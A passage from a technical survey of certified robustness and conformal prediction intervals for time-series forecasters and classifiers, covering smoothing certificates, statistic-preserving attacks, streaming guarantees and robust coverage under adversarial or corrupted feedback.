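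| NIPS-TS-SWAN | TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 11% | 0.013 |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 99% | 0.189 |
| NIPS-TS-CREDITCARD | COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.9% | 0.232 |

Smoothing sometimes improved detection and sometimes harmed it. In the last row, nearly every decision is certified, but the smoothed detector is useless. The certified share includes wrong decisions, so it needs to be read together with the F1 score.

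Some of the radii also look too large. A DTW radius cannot exceed the ℓ2 radius, which is at most 1.23 with these settings, but the study lists maximum radii of 2.24, 2.32 and 2.35 for DeepSVDDTS on three datasets.

In a separate test, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues attacked COUTA with a DTW budget of 1.0. On UCR-1, a single-series dataset, the attack reduced the undefended detector's F1 score from 0.682 to 0.084. The score under attack was 0.761 with a conventional smoothing defence and 0.948 with the new one. The conference abstract highlights this improvement of 18.7 percentage points.

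The budget was far larger than the average certified radius, so the certificate does not explain the gain. The conversion from ℓ2 to DTW cannot explain it either, because it only computes a radius and leaves the detector's decisions unchanged. The gain must come from other differences between the two smoothed detectors, such as the use of the median or of a denoiser.

Most of the proof also applies to forecasters. A forecast of the load at 6 p.m. is a single number, as an anomaly score is, so the same percentiles bound the median forecast for every window in the DTW ball. The operator can centre the ball on the received window because DTW distance is symmetric.

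The certified property is less suitable for forecasting, though. A detector should give the same answer when a series is shifted by an hour, but a forecaster that receives a load curve one hour late will reasonably predict an evening peak one hour late, which can change the 6 p.m. forecast by several megawatts. A more useful certificate would allow the forecast curve to shift too and would limit the DTW distance between the forecasts made before and after the input shift. That requires a new bound on the output, since the existing theorem treats each predicted number separately.

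### Attacks that preserve a series' statistics

In *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) had earlier looked for a replacement for ordinary norms in classification. They found that some series with different labels were very close in ℓ2 distance. In a dataset of chlorine concentrations, the distance was sometimes 0.3 or less, about the average size of a standard attack's perturbations. A perturbed series could therefore belong to another class, in which case a classifier would be right to change its answer.

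Their attack, TSA-STAT, instead limits the change in a few statistics of each channel (the series from one sensor): the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either the skewness or the kurtosis, which describe the shape of the distribution of values. The attack transforms the readings with a polynomial and tunes its coefficients by gradient descent so that the classifier outputs a chosen wrong label while the statistics stay close to their original values.

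Contrary to what Belkhouja and Doppa argue, added perturbations can reach any altered version of a single series that such transformations can, because any altered series equals the original plus some perturbation. The transformation helps when one set of coefficients has to work on many series, since the change to each series then depends on its readings.

They tested the attack on data including WISDM and HAPT, which contain motion-sensor recordings of activities such as walking and sitting. It produced the chosen wrong label in at least 70% of cases in most settings. Attacks computed on a convolutional network also worked against recurrent networks that the attacker had not seen. They succeeded against an LSTM for 50% of the WISDM series and 37% of the HAPT series.

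### What the statistical certificate covers

The certificate is supposed to guarantee the label for every series whose channel means differ from the original by at most some δ. No useful forecaster could have such a guarantee, because reordering the readings can change the forecast while leaving the mean unchanged. The linear forecaster with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 predicts 50.9 MW from readings of 52, 50 and 47 MW, latest first. If an attacker reverses their order, it predicts 48.4 MW, although the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis stay the same. A classifier that separates rising from falling series could not have the guarantee either, because the reversal changes its label.

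The theorem behind the certificate is narrower because it compares classifications under two kinds of Gaussian noise that differ only in their mean. It therefore covers an attacker who adds a constant offset to each channel, as a miscalibrated sensor would, but not other changes that produce the same mean.

The proof uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. For two Gaussians with the same variance s² and means that differ by m, the divergence of order α is αm²/(2s²). The classifier cannot increase this divergence when it turns noisy series into labels. If K is the smallest divergence that would be enough to change the most common label, the label is safe as long as

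m² ≤ 2s²K/α.

More noise should therefore allow a larger offset. But the published theorem puts the variances in the denominator, so the bound for one channel is m² ≤ 2K/(αs²). With a variance of 0.1, the permitted offset is ten times too large.

The mistake probably affects the published results. With a noise variance of 0.1 and 1,000 noisy copies, Belkhouja and Doppa report that about 28% of the WISDM series could tolerate an offset of at least 1. At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 copies can't certify an offset above 0.78 in any channel, even if the noise is the same at every time step. If each time step has its own noise, the limit is about 0.055 for these 200-step series. They also find that certified accuracy declines faster when the noise is larger, which is what the inverted formula would produce.

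A forecaster can still be certified against constant offsets by a simpler method. For each noisy copy, the operator draws a single random number and adds it to every reading. An offset of c is then a shift of size c in one dimension, so the Gaussian shift bound applies to the median forecast. With σ = 0.25 and c = 0.1, the median stays between the 34.5th and 65.5th percentiles, whatever the length of the window. With independent noise on each reading, the percentiles would move further into the tails as the window gets longer. The single-draw certificate covers only constant offsets.

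### Averaging over masked copies

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certificate Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, kept the ℓ2 norm and tried to get larger radii from the same noise. Their method, self-ensemble smoothing, is for classification. A known way to steady a classifier is to average the outputs of several separately trained networks, called a deep ensemble, but training five networks takes five times as long. Dong and colleagues get a similar effect from one network:

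1. Train the network on noisy series in which a random 10% of the readings are set to zero.
2. Choose five random masks, each of which removes about 10% of the time steps, and keep them fixed.
3. For each noisy copy of the input, apply all five masks, average the network's five outputs and record the winning label.
4. Take a vote over 1,000 noisy copies and compute the certified radius from the vote shares.

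The masks must be fixed because the certificate applies to one particular function. The five masks and the averaging count as part of the base model, so the usual theorem holds.

Averaging m outputs with equal variances and a correlation of ζ between each pair multiplies the variance by

(1 + ζ(m − 1))/m.

With five masks and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 60% of its original value. Adding more masks cannot reduce it below 50%, because the outputs are correlated. In the experiments, enlarging the ensemble stopped helping at about five masks of scattered readings or ten masks of continuous stretches.

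A lower variance enlarges the radius because the correct label receives more of the votes. If its lead over the runner-up is Gaussian across the noisy copies, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, it receives 84% of the votes. If the variance falls to 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.77 and the share rises to 90%. With noise of σ = 0.4, the bound of Cohen and colleagues gives a radius of 0.52 instead of 0.40.

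The argument assumes that the masks leave the average output unchanged. Dong and colleagues say this is roughly true when the masks remove few readings, but the results vary between datasets. The table shows the mean certified radius and, in brackets, the accuracy for InceptionTime, a convolutional network, with σ = 0.4.

| Data | One network | Deep ensemble | Masks of scattered readings | Masks of continuous stretches |
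|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine concentration | 0.243 (59.5%) | 0.361 (61.7%) | 0.532 (58.5%) | 0.540 (60.4%) |
| CricketX (hand movements) | 0.814 (83.1%) | 0.862 (84.6%) | 0.862 (84.4%) | 0.874 (81.5%) |
| Synthetic control charts | 0.902 (99.7%) | 0.912 (99.7%) | 0.808 (84.0%) | 0.776 (91.0%) |

The masks more than doubled the radius on the chlorine data with little change in accuracy, but reduced both the radius and accuracy on the synthetic data. Training on the chlorine data took 275 units of time with either type of mask, compared with 277 for one network and 1,338 for the deep ensemble. Certification still needs five network runs per noisy copy.

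The mean radius can be misleading by itself. With σ = 1.6, it reached 3.75 on the chlorine data, close to the maximum that 1,000 copies allow, but accuracy was only 54.5% on a three-class task. The network probably gave most series the same label. The mean also seems to leave out misclassified series, since some of the published values would be impossible if errors counted as zero.

Masks often did worse on LSTM-FCN, which contains a recurrent network. On the synthetic data with σ = 0.4, the radius fell from 0.873 to 0.800 with scattered masks and 0.785 with continuous ones. Dong and colleagues attribute the weak results to recurrent networks' sensitivity to missing values, whereas a convolutional network can draw on neighbouring readings.

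The certificate would be valid for a forecaster without a new proof, because the percentile bound on the median holds for any fixed base model, including one that averages over masks. The argument for a larger radius would have to be redone, because it relies on the lead of one class over another. A narrower spread of noisy forecasts brings the percentiles closer together, but masking may also bias the forecast. If a mask removes the latest reading, the linear forecaster in the example loses 60% of its total weight.

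### Certificates for a continuous stream

An attacker who watches a stream can wait for the moment when an error matters most. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, give the example of a trading algorithm that is about to buy or sell. They limit the average change per item over the whole stream and let the attacker decide how to distribute it. This describes the attacker better than a separate certificate for each window with the same budget every time.

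If the stream is a year of hourly readings and an attacker may change them by an average of 0.02 MW, the changes can total 175 MW, which is enough to falsify 35 readings by 5 MW each.

The model takes the latest w items as input, and each prediction gets a score between 0 and 1. In classification, the score is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The defence adds Gaussian noise to the items once and runs the model once, so it needs no more computation than the original model. The guarantee applies to the expected score, averaged over the noise and the stream.

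Let ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1, the total-variation bound for a change of size d. The proof has three steps:

1. Replace the items in a window by their attacked versions one at a time. Each replacement changes the expected score by at most ψ of its size, so the total change for the window is at most the sum of these values.
2. Add up over the stream. Each item appears in at most w windows, so its contribution counts at most w times.
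3. Use the fact that ψ rises more and more slowly. For a given average change, the sum is largest when all the changes are equal.

If the average change is at most r, the average score therefore falls by at most

w · ψ(r).

The bound does not depend on the length of the stream, but it grows with the window size. The same bound holds if the attacker can give a reading a different false value in every window that contains it, so the consistency that Su and colleagues require of realistic attackers does not strengthen the guarantee.

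For long windows, the bound w · ψ(r) can exceed 1, which makes it uninformative. With Gaussian noise, treating each window as a single perturbation gives a tighter bound. The ℓ2 size of the changes in a window is at most the sum of their sizes, which averages at most w · r over the stream, so the score falls by at most ψ(w · r). The table compares the two bounds for an average change of 0.02σ. The second column of bounds is a new calculation.

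| Window length | Published bound, w · ψ(r) | Tighter bound, ψ(w · r) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |
| 24 | 19 percentage points | 19 percentage points |
| 168 | no information | 91 percentage points |

No general bound can improve on the last column, because an attacker can change only every w-th reading, by w · r. Every window then contains one falsified reading, and for the least favourable model the score falls by exactly ψ(w · r). The guarantee is therefore weak for long windows because of the threat model, in which one false reading can affect many predictions.

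Kumar and colleagues point to related work on reinforcement learning in which the guarantee weakens as the stream gets longer, because each decision can depend on everything before it. A recurrent forecaster that never resets its hidden state would have the same problem, so the operator would have to reset that state at the start of each window.

The experiments used classifiers to recognise spoken digits in audio and six activities, such as walking and lying down, from motion sensors. In both tasks, the main window contained two blocks of readings. An audio block had 4,000 samples, covering a quarter of a second, and a motion block had 250 readings from each of six channels, covering five seconds. A window of two blocks therefore held 8,000 values for audio and 3,000 for motion, with the change to each block measured as one ℓ2 distance.

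Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed models by looking for the smallest change that would cause an error and making it only when the running average of changes stayed within the limit. Measured accuracy stayed above the certified level on both tasks, whether the attacker could alter each item only once or again in every window. Certificates were stronger for shorter windows, as the theorem predicts. With noise of 0.8 on the audio, an average change of 0.4 per block is guaranteed to lower accuracy by at most 39 percentage points. Spread evenly over a block, that change is only 0.006 per sample, on a scale from 0 to 1.

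This theorem needs the least adaptation for forecasting, because it holds for any score between 0 and 1. The operator could set the score to 1 if the forecast is within 3 MW of the actual load and 0 otherwise. If 95% of the noisy forecasts meet that standard on clean data, the theorem guarantees that at least 76% will meet it under attack, for a window of 24 readings and an average change of 0.02σ. An error in megawatts has no upper limit, so the operator would need to cap it and divide by the cap to get a score the theorem covers.

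The operator should also draw fresh noise for every forecast. The proof assumes that the false readings are fixed before the noise is drawn, and if the noise were reused, an attacker who could infer it from earlier forecasts might exploit it. Even with fresh noise, the guarantee covers only the average. In the example, up to 24% of the forecasts may miss by more than 3 MW, and the attacker can time the extra errors for the evening peaks.

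## Prediction intervals with guaranteed coverage on time series

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build intervals around forecasts. Unlike a stability certificate, these intervals address how far the actual load may be from the forecast. The method works with any forecaster because it uses only the forecasts and the outcomes.

### Split conformal prediction

Suppose an operator has a trained forecaster and nine hours of data that the forecaster did not see in training. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

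1. Forecast each of the nine hours and sort the absolute errors. In MW, they are 0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.0, 2.6, 3.1 and 4.5.
2. Choose α, the share of outcomes that may fall outside the interval, for example 20%.
3. Compute the rank k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of errors. Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8.
4. Use the k-th smallest error as the half-width. The eighth is 3.1 MW, so a forecast of 50.9 MW gets an interval from 47.8 to 54.0 MW.

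For 90% coverage, the rank is 9 and the half-width is 4.5 MW. For 95%, the rank is 10, but there are only nine past errors, so the interval has to be infinite. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 past errors.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the nine old errors and the new one could have arrived in any order with equal probability. If there are no ties, the new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. It is no larger than the k-th smallest old error exactly when its own rank is at most k, so

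P(the interval contains the outcome) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the example this is 8/10. The proof doesn't require an accurate forecaster, since a poor one gets wide intervals. The probability is an average over possible sets of past errors as well as over new hours, so an unlucky set of nine can give intervals that are too narrow.

### How a trend or a regime change breaks the guarantee

Suppose the load is growing and the forecaster lags behind, so that each error is slightly larger than the one before. The new error then always ranks highest, so every finite interval misses the actual load. Coverage is 0% no matter how many past errors the operator collects.

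A change of regime reduces coverage less severely. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 MW, the 90% interval is about ±3.3 MW. If a heatwave doubles the standard deviation to 4 MW, the same interval covers only 59% of outcomes.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that in a simulation with an abrupt shift, the coverage of split conformal prediction fell to about 84%, against a target of 90%. Coverage was even lower, at 81%, when the method used only a window of recent errors.

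### Methods that make assumptions about the errors

One group of fixes replaces exchangeability with weaker assumptions. EnbPI trains an ensemble of forecasters on random resamples of the training data. For each training point, it averages the predictions of only the models that were not trained on that point, which gives realistic errors without setting any data aside. It then keeps a sliding window of the latest errors. SPCI trains a second model to predict the quantiles of the next error. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) explains that EnbPI uses the quantiles of past errors directly, while SPCI makes them depend on the most recent errors.

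EnbPI's coverage guarantee is approximate and holds only as the series grows long. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) reports that the guarantee requires errors whose behaviour does not change over time and whose dependence on earlier errors fades quickly. SPCI's guarantee also holds only as the series grows long, and it requires the second model to learn the right quantiles.

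Sabashvili tested both methods on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, forecasting 12 months ahead with ARIMA, a classical statistical model. Neither reached 90% coverage, and SPCI had the lowest coverage. Split conformal prediction with a separate set of errors for each month ahead reached 90% and had the best combined score for interval width and misses. All the methods ran with default settings, so tuning might have helped the two that fell short.

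In the simulated shift, EnbPI kept its coverage near 90%, but it gave the widest intervals in the stable simulations. SPCI also runs slowly, taking about 18 to 27 times as long as split conformal prediction in *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2026).

Weighted methods give recent errors more influence on the quantile. If the operator fixes the weights in advance, a theorem by Barber and colleagues limits the loss of coverage. Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, describe the limit as a weighted sum of how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes when each past error trades places with the new one.

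For example, suppose the errors are independent, their distribution changed completely 50 hours ago, and each hour further back multiplies the weight by 0.99. The errors from before the change still carry 60% of the weight, so coverage may fall short by up to 60 percentage points. With a factor of 0.95, the shortfall is at most 7 points. With a factor below 0.9, the past errors have too little total weight to support a 90% interval, so the interval has to be infinite, as it was for 95% coverage with nine errors.

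### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped all assumptions about the data. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), replaces the fixed α in the quantile calculation with a level α_t that changes after every outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

The term err_t is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the next interval, so nine hits cancel one miss. If α_t falls below 0, the interval is infinite, and if it rises above 1, the interval is empty.

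The proof of the guarantee has two steps:

1. The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. One update moves it by less than γ. Once it is below 0, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so the next update raises it. Once it is above 1, the empty interval must miss, so the next update lowers it.
2. Adding up the updates over T steps gives α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(Tα − number of misses). Dividing by Tγ and using the limits from the first step gives

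|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.18 after 1,000 hourly forecasts (about six weeks) and 0.018 after 10,000 (about 14 months).

The bound is tighter for excess misses. Because the final level cannot be below −γ, the miss rate can exceed α by at most (α₁ + γ)/(Tγ), which is 0.021 after 1,000 hours. At most 12.1% of the operator's intervals therefore missed. The larger figure of 0.18 allows for intervals that are too wide and miss too rarely.

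A larger step size γ tightens the bound but makes the intervals less stable. Raising γ from 0.005 to 0.05 lowers the bound after 1,000 hours from 0.18 to 0.019. But three misses in a row then push the level from 0.1 to below 0, which makes the next interval infinite. With γ = 0.005, this takes 23 misses in a row.

### Full coverage from useless intervals

The proof requires no assumptions about where the outcomes come from, so the bound holds even if an attacker chooses them. The bound can be this general because the intervals may grow without limit.

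A trader who can push a market price outside any finite interval can make every finite interval miss, even though long-run coverage is exactly 90%. After enough misses, α_t falls below 0 and the intervals become infinite. Nine infinite intervals in a row bring α_t back to 0 or just above it, the next interval is finite, and the trader makes it miss. The cycle then repeats, with one miss in every ten intervals.

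Programmers often restrict the level to prevent infinite intervals. For example, in *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) keep it between 0.005 and 0.5 and point out that the long-run result applies only to the unrestricted update. With the restriction, the trader could make every interval miss.

A method can meet a 90% coverage target without using the data by outputting infinite intervals 90% of the time and empty ones 10% of the time. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) uses a version of this example, with the largest possible half-width instead of an infinite one, to argue for a second criterion, regret.

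Regret compares a method's loss with that of the best fixed half-width the operator could have chosen in hindsight. For 90% intervals, each hour adds a loss of 0.1 for every megawatt by which the half-width exceeds the actual error, or 0.9 for every megawatt by which it falls short. Suppose every error is 10 MW, and the data-blind method uses a half-width of 20 MW in 90% of hours and zero in the rest. Its average loss is 1.8 per hour, while a fixed half-width of 10 MW has no loss, so its regret grows by an average of 1.8 per hour. A method whose average regret shrinks towards zero cannot keep behaving this way.

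Low regret and correct coverage are separate properties. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that low regret implies coverage close to the target when the errors are independent draws from one smooth distribution, which is rarely true of a time series. For a method designed for randomly mislabelled data, *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives a regret bound that grows in proportion to T with a constant step size and to √T with a shrinking one. However, a shrinking step size makes the method respond more slowly to later changes in the data.

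No method can guarantee both narrow intervals and the target coverage on every sequence. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, proves that if a method keeps its average width within a fixed factor of the best fixed interval, some sequences will make its misses exceed αT by a multiplicative factor. On exchangeable data, a method can achieve both goals. An operator who expects an attacker therefore has to choose between extra misses and very wide intervals.

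### Coverage over shorter periods

Coverage can be on target in the long run but poor for months at a time, so researchers also measure it over shorter periods. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of stock prices and averaged coverage over 500 trading days. They show results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because intervals with a fixed α clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed-α intervals failed during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage varied no more than it would if each interval independently had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

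That result depended on dividing each error by the predicted volatility. Without this division, ACI's local coverage varied much more. Gibbs and Candès also bound the typical gap between the chance of a miss at one step and the target miss rate, under a simplified model of how the data change. Even if the right level never changed and the quantiles were otherwise perfect, the bound would allow a root-mean-square gap of 5 percentage points with γ = 0.005, because α_t keeps fluctuating.

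Conformal PID control, a later method, applies the feedback directly to the half-width. It also corrects for accumulated misses and can add a forecast of the next error. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) simulated a series whose values suddenly increased. Coverage fell temporarily for all six methods tested, but less for those based on PID control than for two extensions of ACI.

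### Comparisons on real series

Wang and Girolimetto compared five methods on electricity prices in New South Wales in April 2026. The point forecasts came from the Australian market operator, and each method used two days of past errors before issuing its first intervals. Prices ranged from −20 to 204 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour. Lower Winkler scores in the table are better. For a 90% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 20 times any distance by which the price fell outside it.

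| Method | Coverage, 15 min ahead | Mean width | Winkler score | Coverage, 60 min ahead | Mean width | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90.5% | 38.4 | 58.1 | 90.7% | 67.8 | 118.2 |
| Weighted | 91.1% | 40.7 | 57.8 | 90.0% | 76.6 | 132.4 |
| ACI | 89.8% | 38.2 | 58.0 | 90.0% | 74.4 | 128.9 |
| Conformal PID | 89.5% | 26.2 | 44.8 | 88.6% | 81.2 | 147.3 |
| AcMCP | 89.1% | 34.7 | 56.4 | 89.0% | 60.1 | 121.4 |

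AcMCP is a variant of PID control that also models how errors at different horizons depend on each other. All five methods came within about 1.5 percentage points of the target coverage, but they differed more in interval width. PID control had by far the narrowest intervals at 15 minutes and the widest at 60 minutes. Over all four horizons, plain split conformal prediction had the best Winkler score, 89.1, compared with 94.7 for ACI. Coverage over 25-hour periods still fluctuated appreciably for every method.

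The ranking was different in Opoku and Banahene's study of nine public series, where PID control and a scaled version of ACI came closest to the target coverage. The scaled version divides each error by the average of the previous 20. Opoku and Banahene found no clear benefit on these series from their attempt to improve on ACI by giving more weight to past errors from periods with similar cycles. Favouring recent errors worked at least as well and, in a check added after the main experiments, reduced the average coverage error from 9.0 percentage points for ACI to 3.9.

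Other kinds of similarity may be more useful. On German electricity data, weights based on the time of year narrowed the intervals by 23% at equal coverage, though they did not beat ACI across all nine series. *Attention-Based Feature Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a network's internal features to measure errors and to find similar past cases. The largest reported reduction in interval width relative to ACI is 88%.

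### When the recorded outcome is wrong

ACI requires feedback on whether each interval contained the outcome. Gibbs and Candès assume that this feedback arrives before the next forecast, but the outcome of a day-ahead forecast arrives 24 hours later. Wang and Girolimetto note that nobody has established a long-run guarantee for the version of ACI that works with such delays. PID control and AcMCP have such a guarantee for each horizon, provided that the errors are bounded and the correction for accumulated misses is strong enough.

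If a compromised meter supplies the outcomes, the guarantee applies to the recorded loads and not to the true ones. Suppose an attacker makes the meter report exactly the forecast load every hour. Every interval then appears to contain the true load, so after 1,000 hours α_t has risen from 0.1 to 0.6, and the half-width is only the 40th percentile of the past errors. The false readings also add zeros to the past errors, which narrows the intervals further.

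In May 2026, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, analysed what happens when some of the hit-or-miss reports are false. Their basic method adjusts the half-width directly, raising it by η(1 − α) after a reported miss and lowering it by ηα after a reported hit, where η is the step size. With correct reports, its miss rate converges to α, as with ACI. With false reports, adding up the updates shows that, as long as the half-width stays bounded,

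true miss rate ≈ α + (hidden misses − false misses)/T

over a long period. A hidden miss is a miss reported as a hit, and a false miss is the reverse. An attacker who hides half of all misses therefore doubles the true miss rate from 10% to 20%, while the reported rate stays at 10%. If the attacker hides nine out of ten, every interval can miss.

Random errors have the opposite effect. Suppose each report is wrong with probability p. Since hits are about nine times as common as misses, false misses outnumber hidden ones, and the intervals become too wide. With p = 5%, the method settles at a true miss rate of 5.6%. Above p = 10%, even an interval that always contains the outcome has a reported miss rate of more than 10%, so the half-width keeps growing. These figures are new calculations for this report. Wang and colleagues prove a general bound that allows a long-run deviation of up to 2p,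 or 10 percentage points for p = 5%.

The first correction, filtering, ignores reports that cannot be true. A reported miss must be false if the half-width is at least as large as the largest possible error, and a reported hit must be false if the half-width is below zero. Filtering stops the half-width from drifting away, but false reports at half-widths between these limits still bias it.

The second correction also estimates how often the reports are wrong. In the first 50 rounds, the method issues 45 intervals that contain every possible outcome and five that contain none, so each false report is obvious. It then adjusts later counts for the error rate. If the rate is 10%, a reported miss counts as 1.125 misses and a reported hit as −0.125, which makes the count correct on average. For faults that persist, the method tests the reports periodically and assumes that they remain correct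 or false until the next test.

Wang and colleagues tested the corrections on images. For a classifier with 100 possible labels and a 90% target, the uncorrected method's coverage rose close to 100%, and its prediction sets grew to include nearly every label. Filtering lowered the coverage and shrank the sets, but coverage remained above the target. With compensation, coverage stayed close to 90% across the error rates tested. In a second experiment, on predicted ratings of photographs, the reports alternated between long correct and long false periods and were wrong half the time. Compensation kept coverage near the target when tests were frequent, but coverage drifted upwards when the gap between tests was too long compared with the length of a fault.

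Compensation requires issuing some deliberately useless intervals, and 50 of them give only a rough estimate of p. If the true value is 10%, the estimate is typically off by about 4 percentage points, which shifts coverage by about the same amount. The test intervals are also easy to recognise because they are infinite or empty, so an attacker could send correct reports during the tests and false ones afterwards. Compensation therefore suits faulty sensors and noisy connections better than it suits deliberate attacks.

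### Single hours, whole days and the centre of the interval

Coverage of 90% over the whole day does not guarantee 90% coverage at any particular hour. Suppose the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 MW for 21 hours of the day and 4 MW for the three hours of the evening peak. A half-width of about 2.2 MW then gives 90% coverage over the day, but 97% outside the peak and only 41% during it. The operator can calibrate the peak hours separately, though this leaves fewer past errors for each calculation.

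The guarantee also does not ensure that a whole day's loads will stay within their intervals. With 90% coverage in each hour, the load falls outside its interval in an average of 2.4 hours a day. To cover all 24 hours with 90% probability, the operator can give each hour a miss rate of 0.1/24, so that the chances of a miss add up to at most 10%. Each interval then needs 99.6% coverage, which requires at least 239 past errors for each hour of the day.

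Coverage also does not limit how far an attacker can move the centre of the interval. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 MW, and an attacker alters the input so that every forecast is 5 MW too high. After the resulting misses, an online method widens the intervals from ±3.3 to about ±7.6 MW, which restores 90% coverage. The central forecast is still 5 MW too high, and an operator who schedules generation from it will buy 5 MW too much every hour.

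## Prediction intervals that keep their coverage under attack

An online conformal method widens its intervals only after an attacker has made them miss some true values. A certificate gives an upper bound on how far an attacker can move the forecast, so an operator who has one can widen the intervals in advance. Conformal prediction then only has to cover the forecaster's ordinary errors.

### Adding the certified shift to the half-width

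Suppose split conformal prediction on clean data gives a half-width q, so the clean error |y − f(x)| is at most q with probability 1 − α or more. The operator receives an altered window x′, and a certificate proves that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ Δ. Whenever the clean error is at most q, the triangle inequality gives

|y − f(x′)| ≤ |y − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ q + Δ.

The interval f(x′) ± (q + Δ) therefore contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee covers every perturbation within the budget, even if the attacker knows the outcome in advance, because no attack can change the clean error.

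If each reading may be off by up to 0.5 MW, the largest possible change in the forecast of a linear forecaster with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is exactly Δ = 0.5 MW. From the true readings it forecasts 50.9 MW, and a half-width of q = 2.0 MW gives an interval from 48.9 to 52.9 MW. An attacker who lowers all three readings by 0.5 MW moves the interval to between 48.4 and 52.4 MW, which excludes a load of 52.7 MW. Increasing the half-width to q + Δ = 2.5 MW widens the attacked interval to between 47.9 and 52.9 MW, so it contains the whole clean interval.

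The table shows the coverage if the clean errors are Gaussian and 90% of them are within 2.0 MW.

| Attack | Half-width 2.0 MW | Half-width 2.5 MW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 96% |
| Always lowers the forecast by 0.5 MW | 87% | 94% |
| Moves the forecast 0.5 MW away from an outcome known in advance | 78% | 90% |

The operator pays for this protection with intervals that are 25% wider and that cover more than necessary when nobody attacks.

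In *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023) show that, for any error score, adding M to the threshold preserves coverage if no permitted perturbation can raise the score by more than M. They also propose a weaker guarantee that covers most perturbations instead of all. For a 90% target, the operator can require that in 95% of cases the prediction interval covers the outcome for at least 94.7% of random perturbations, since 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90. This weaker guarantee suits random sensor noise but not deliberate attacks, because an attacker can pick one of the remaining perturbations.

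### Where to compute the shift

The proof requires a bound Δ on the distance between the forecast the operator received and the one the true window would have produced. As with other certificates, the operator can compute Δ at the received window.

The operator can use a single value of Δ only if it holds at every window, as a Lipschitz bound does. An average over clean test windows does not guarantee this. If Δ is 0.2 MW at most hours and 3 MW at the evening peak, the average may be about 0.5 MW, which leaves the peak unprotected.

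Bound propagation often gives a range that is lopsided around the forecast, so the operator can extend each end of the interval separately. For the load forecaster with one ReLU unit, the forecast was 50.4 MW and its range under attack was 48.9 to 51.4 MW. With q = 2.0 MW, the interval runs from 46.9 to 53.4 MW. Using the larger, downward shift of 1.5 MW on both sides would raise the upper end to 53.9 MW for no benefit.

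### Smoothing the error score

Gendler and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, randomly smoothed conformal prediction, in 2022. It averages an error score between 0 and 1 over many noisy copies of the input, so the Gaussian shift bound limits how far an attacker can move the average. If the average is 0.90 and r/σ = 0.4, an attacker can raise it to at most 0.954. Once Φ⁻¹ is applied, an attacker can move any average by at most r/σ, so the operator adds r/σ to the threshold.

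The original method treats an average over a finite number of noisy copies as exact, so its guarantee holds only as the number of copies approaches infinity. Yan and colleagues corrected this in 2024, but the correction can make the predictions useless. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues tested the corrected method on three image datasets with 1,024 noisy copies, and its prediction sets contained every possible label. One correction alone adds 0.058 to a threshold that cannot exceed 1, so if the threshold was above about 0.94 before the correction, the set includes every label.

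*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) tightens the bound by using the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the noisy scores instead of only their mean. Suppose every noisy score is between 0.45 and 0.55, with a mean of 0.5. With r/σ = 0.4, the bound based on the mean allows the mean to rise to 0.655. The CDF shows that no score exceeds 0.55, so the mean cannot either. In the paper's experiments, using the CDF gave smaller prediction sets at every radius, and the advantage grew with the radius.

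Smoothing the score for a load forecast would again require a cap on the score, so it is simpler to smooth the forecast itself. The operator then adds the shift from the percentile bound to a half-width calibrated on the same smoothed forecaster. Because the percentile bound can fail with a small probability η, the operator has to calibrate for a miss rate of α − η. The calibration also needs a small allowance for the sampling error in each median.

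### Verified bounds

Jeary and colleagues replaced smoothing with bound propagation in a method called verifiably robust conformal prediction (VRCP). They describe it as the first robust conformal method for regression and the first to support norms other than ℓ2. It comes in two versions:

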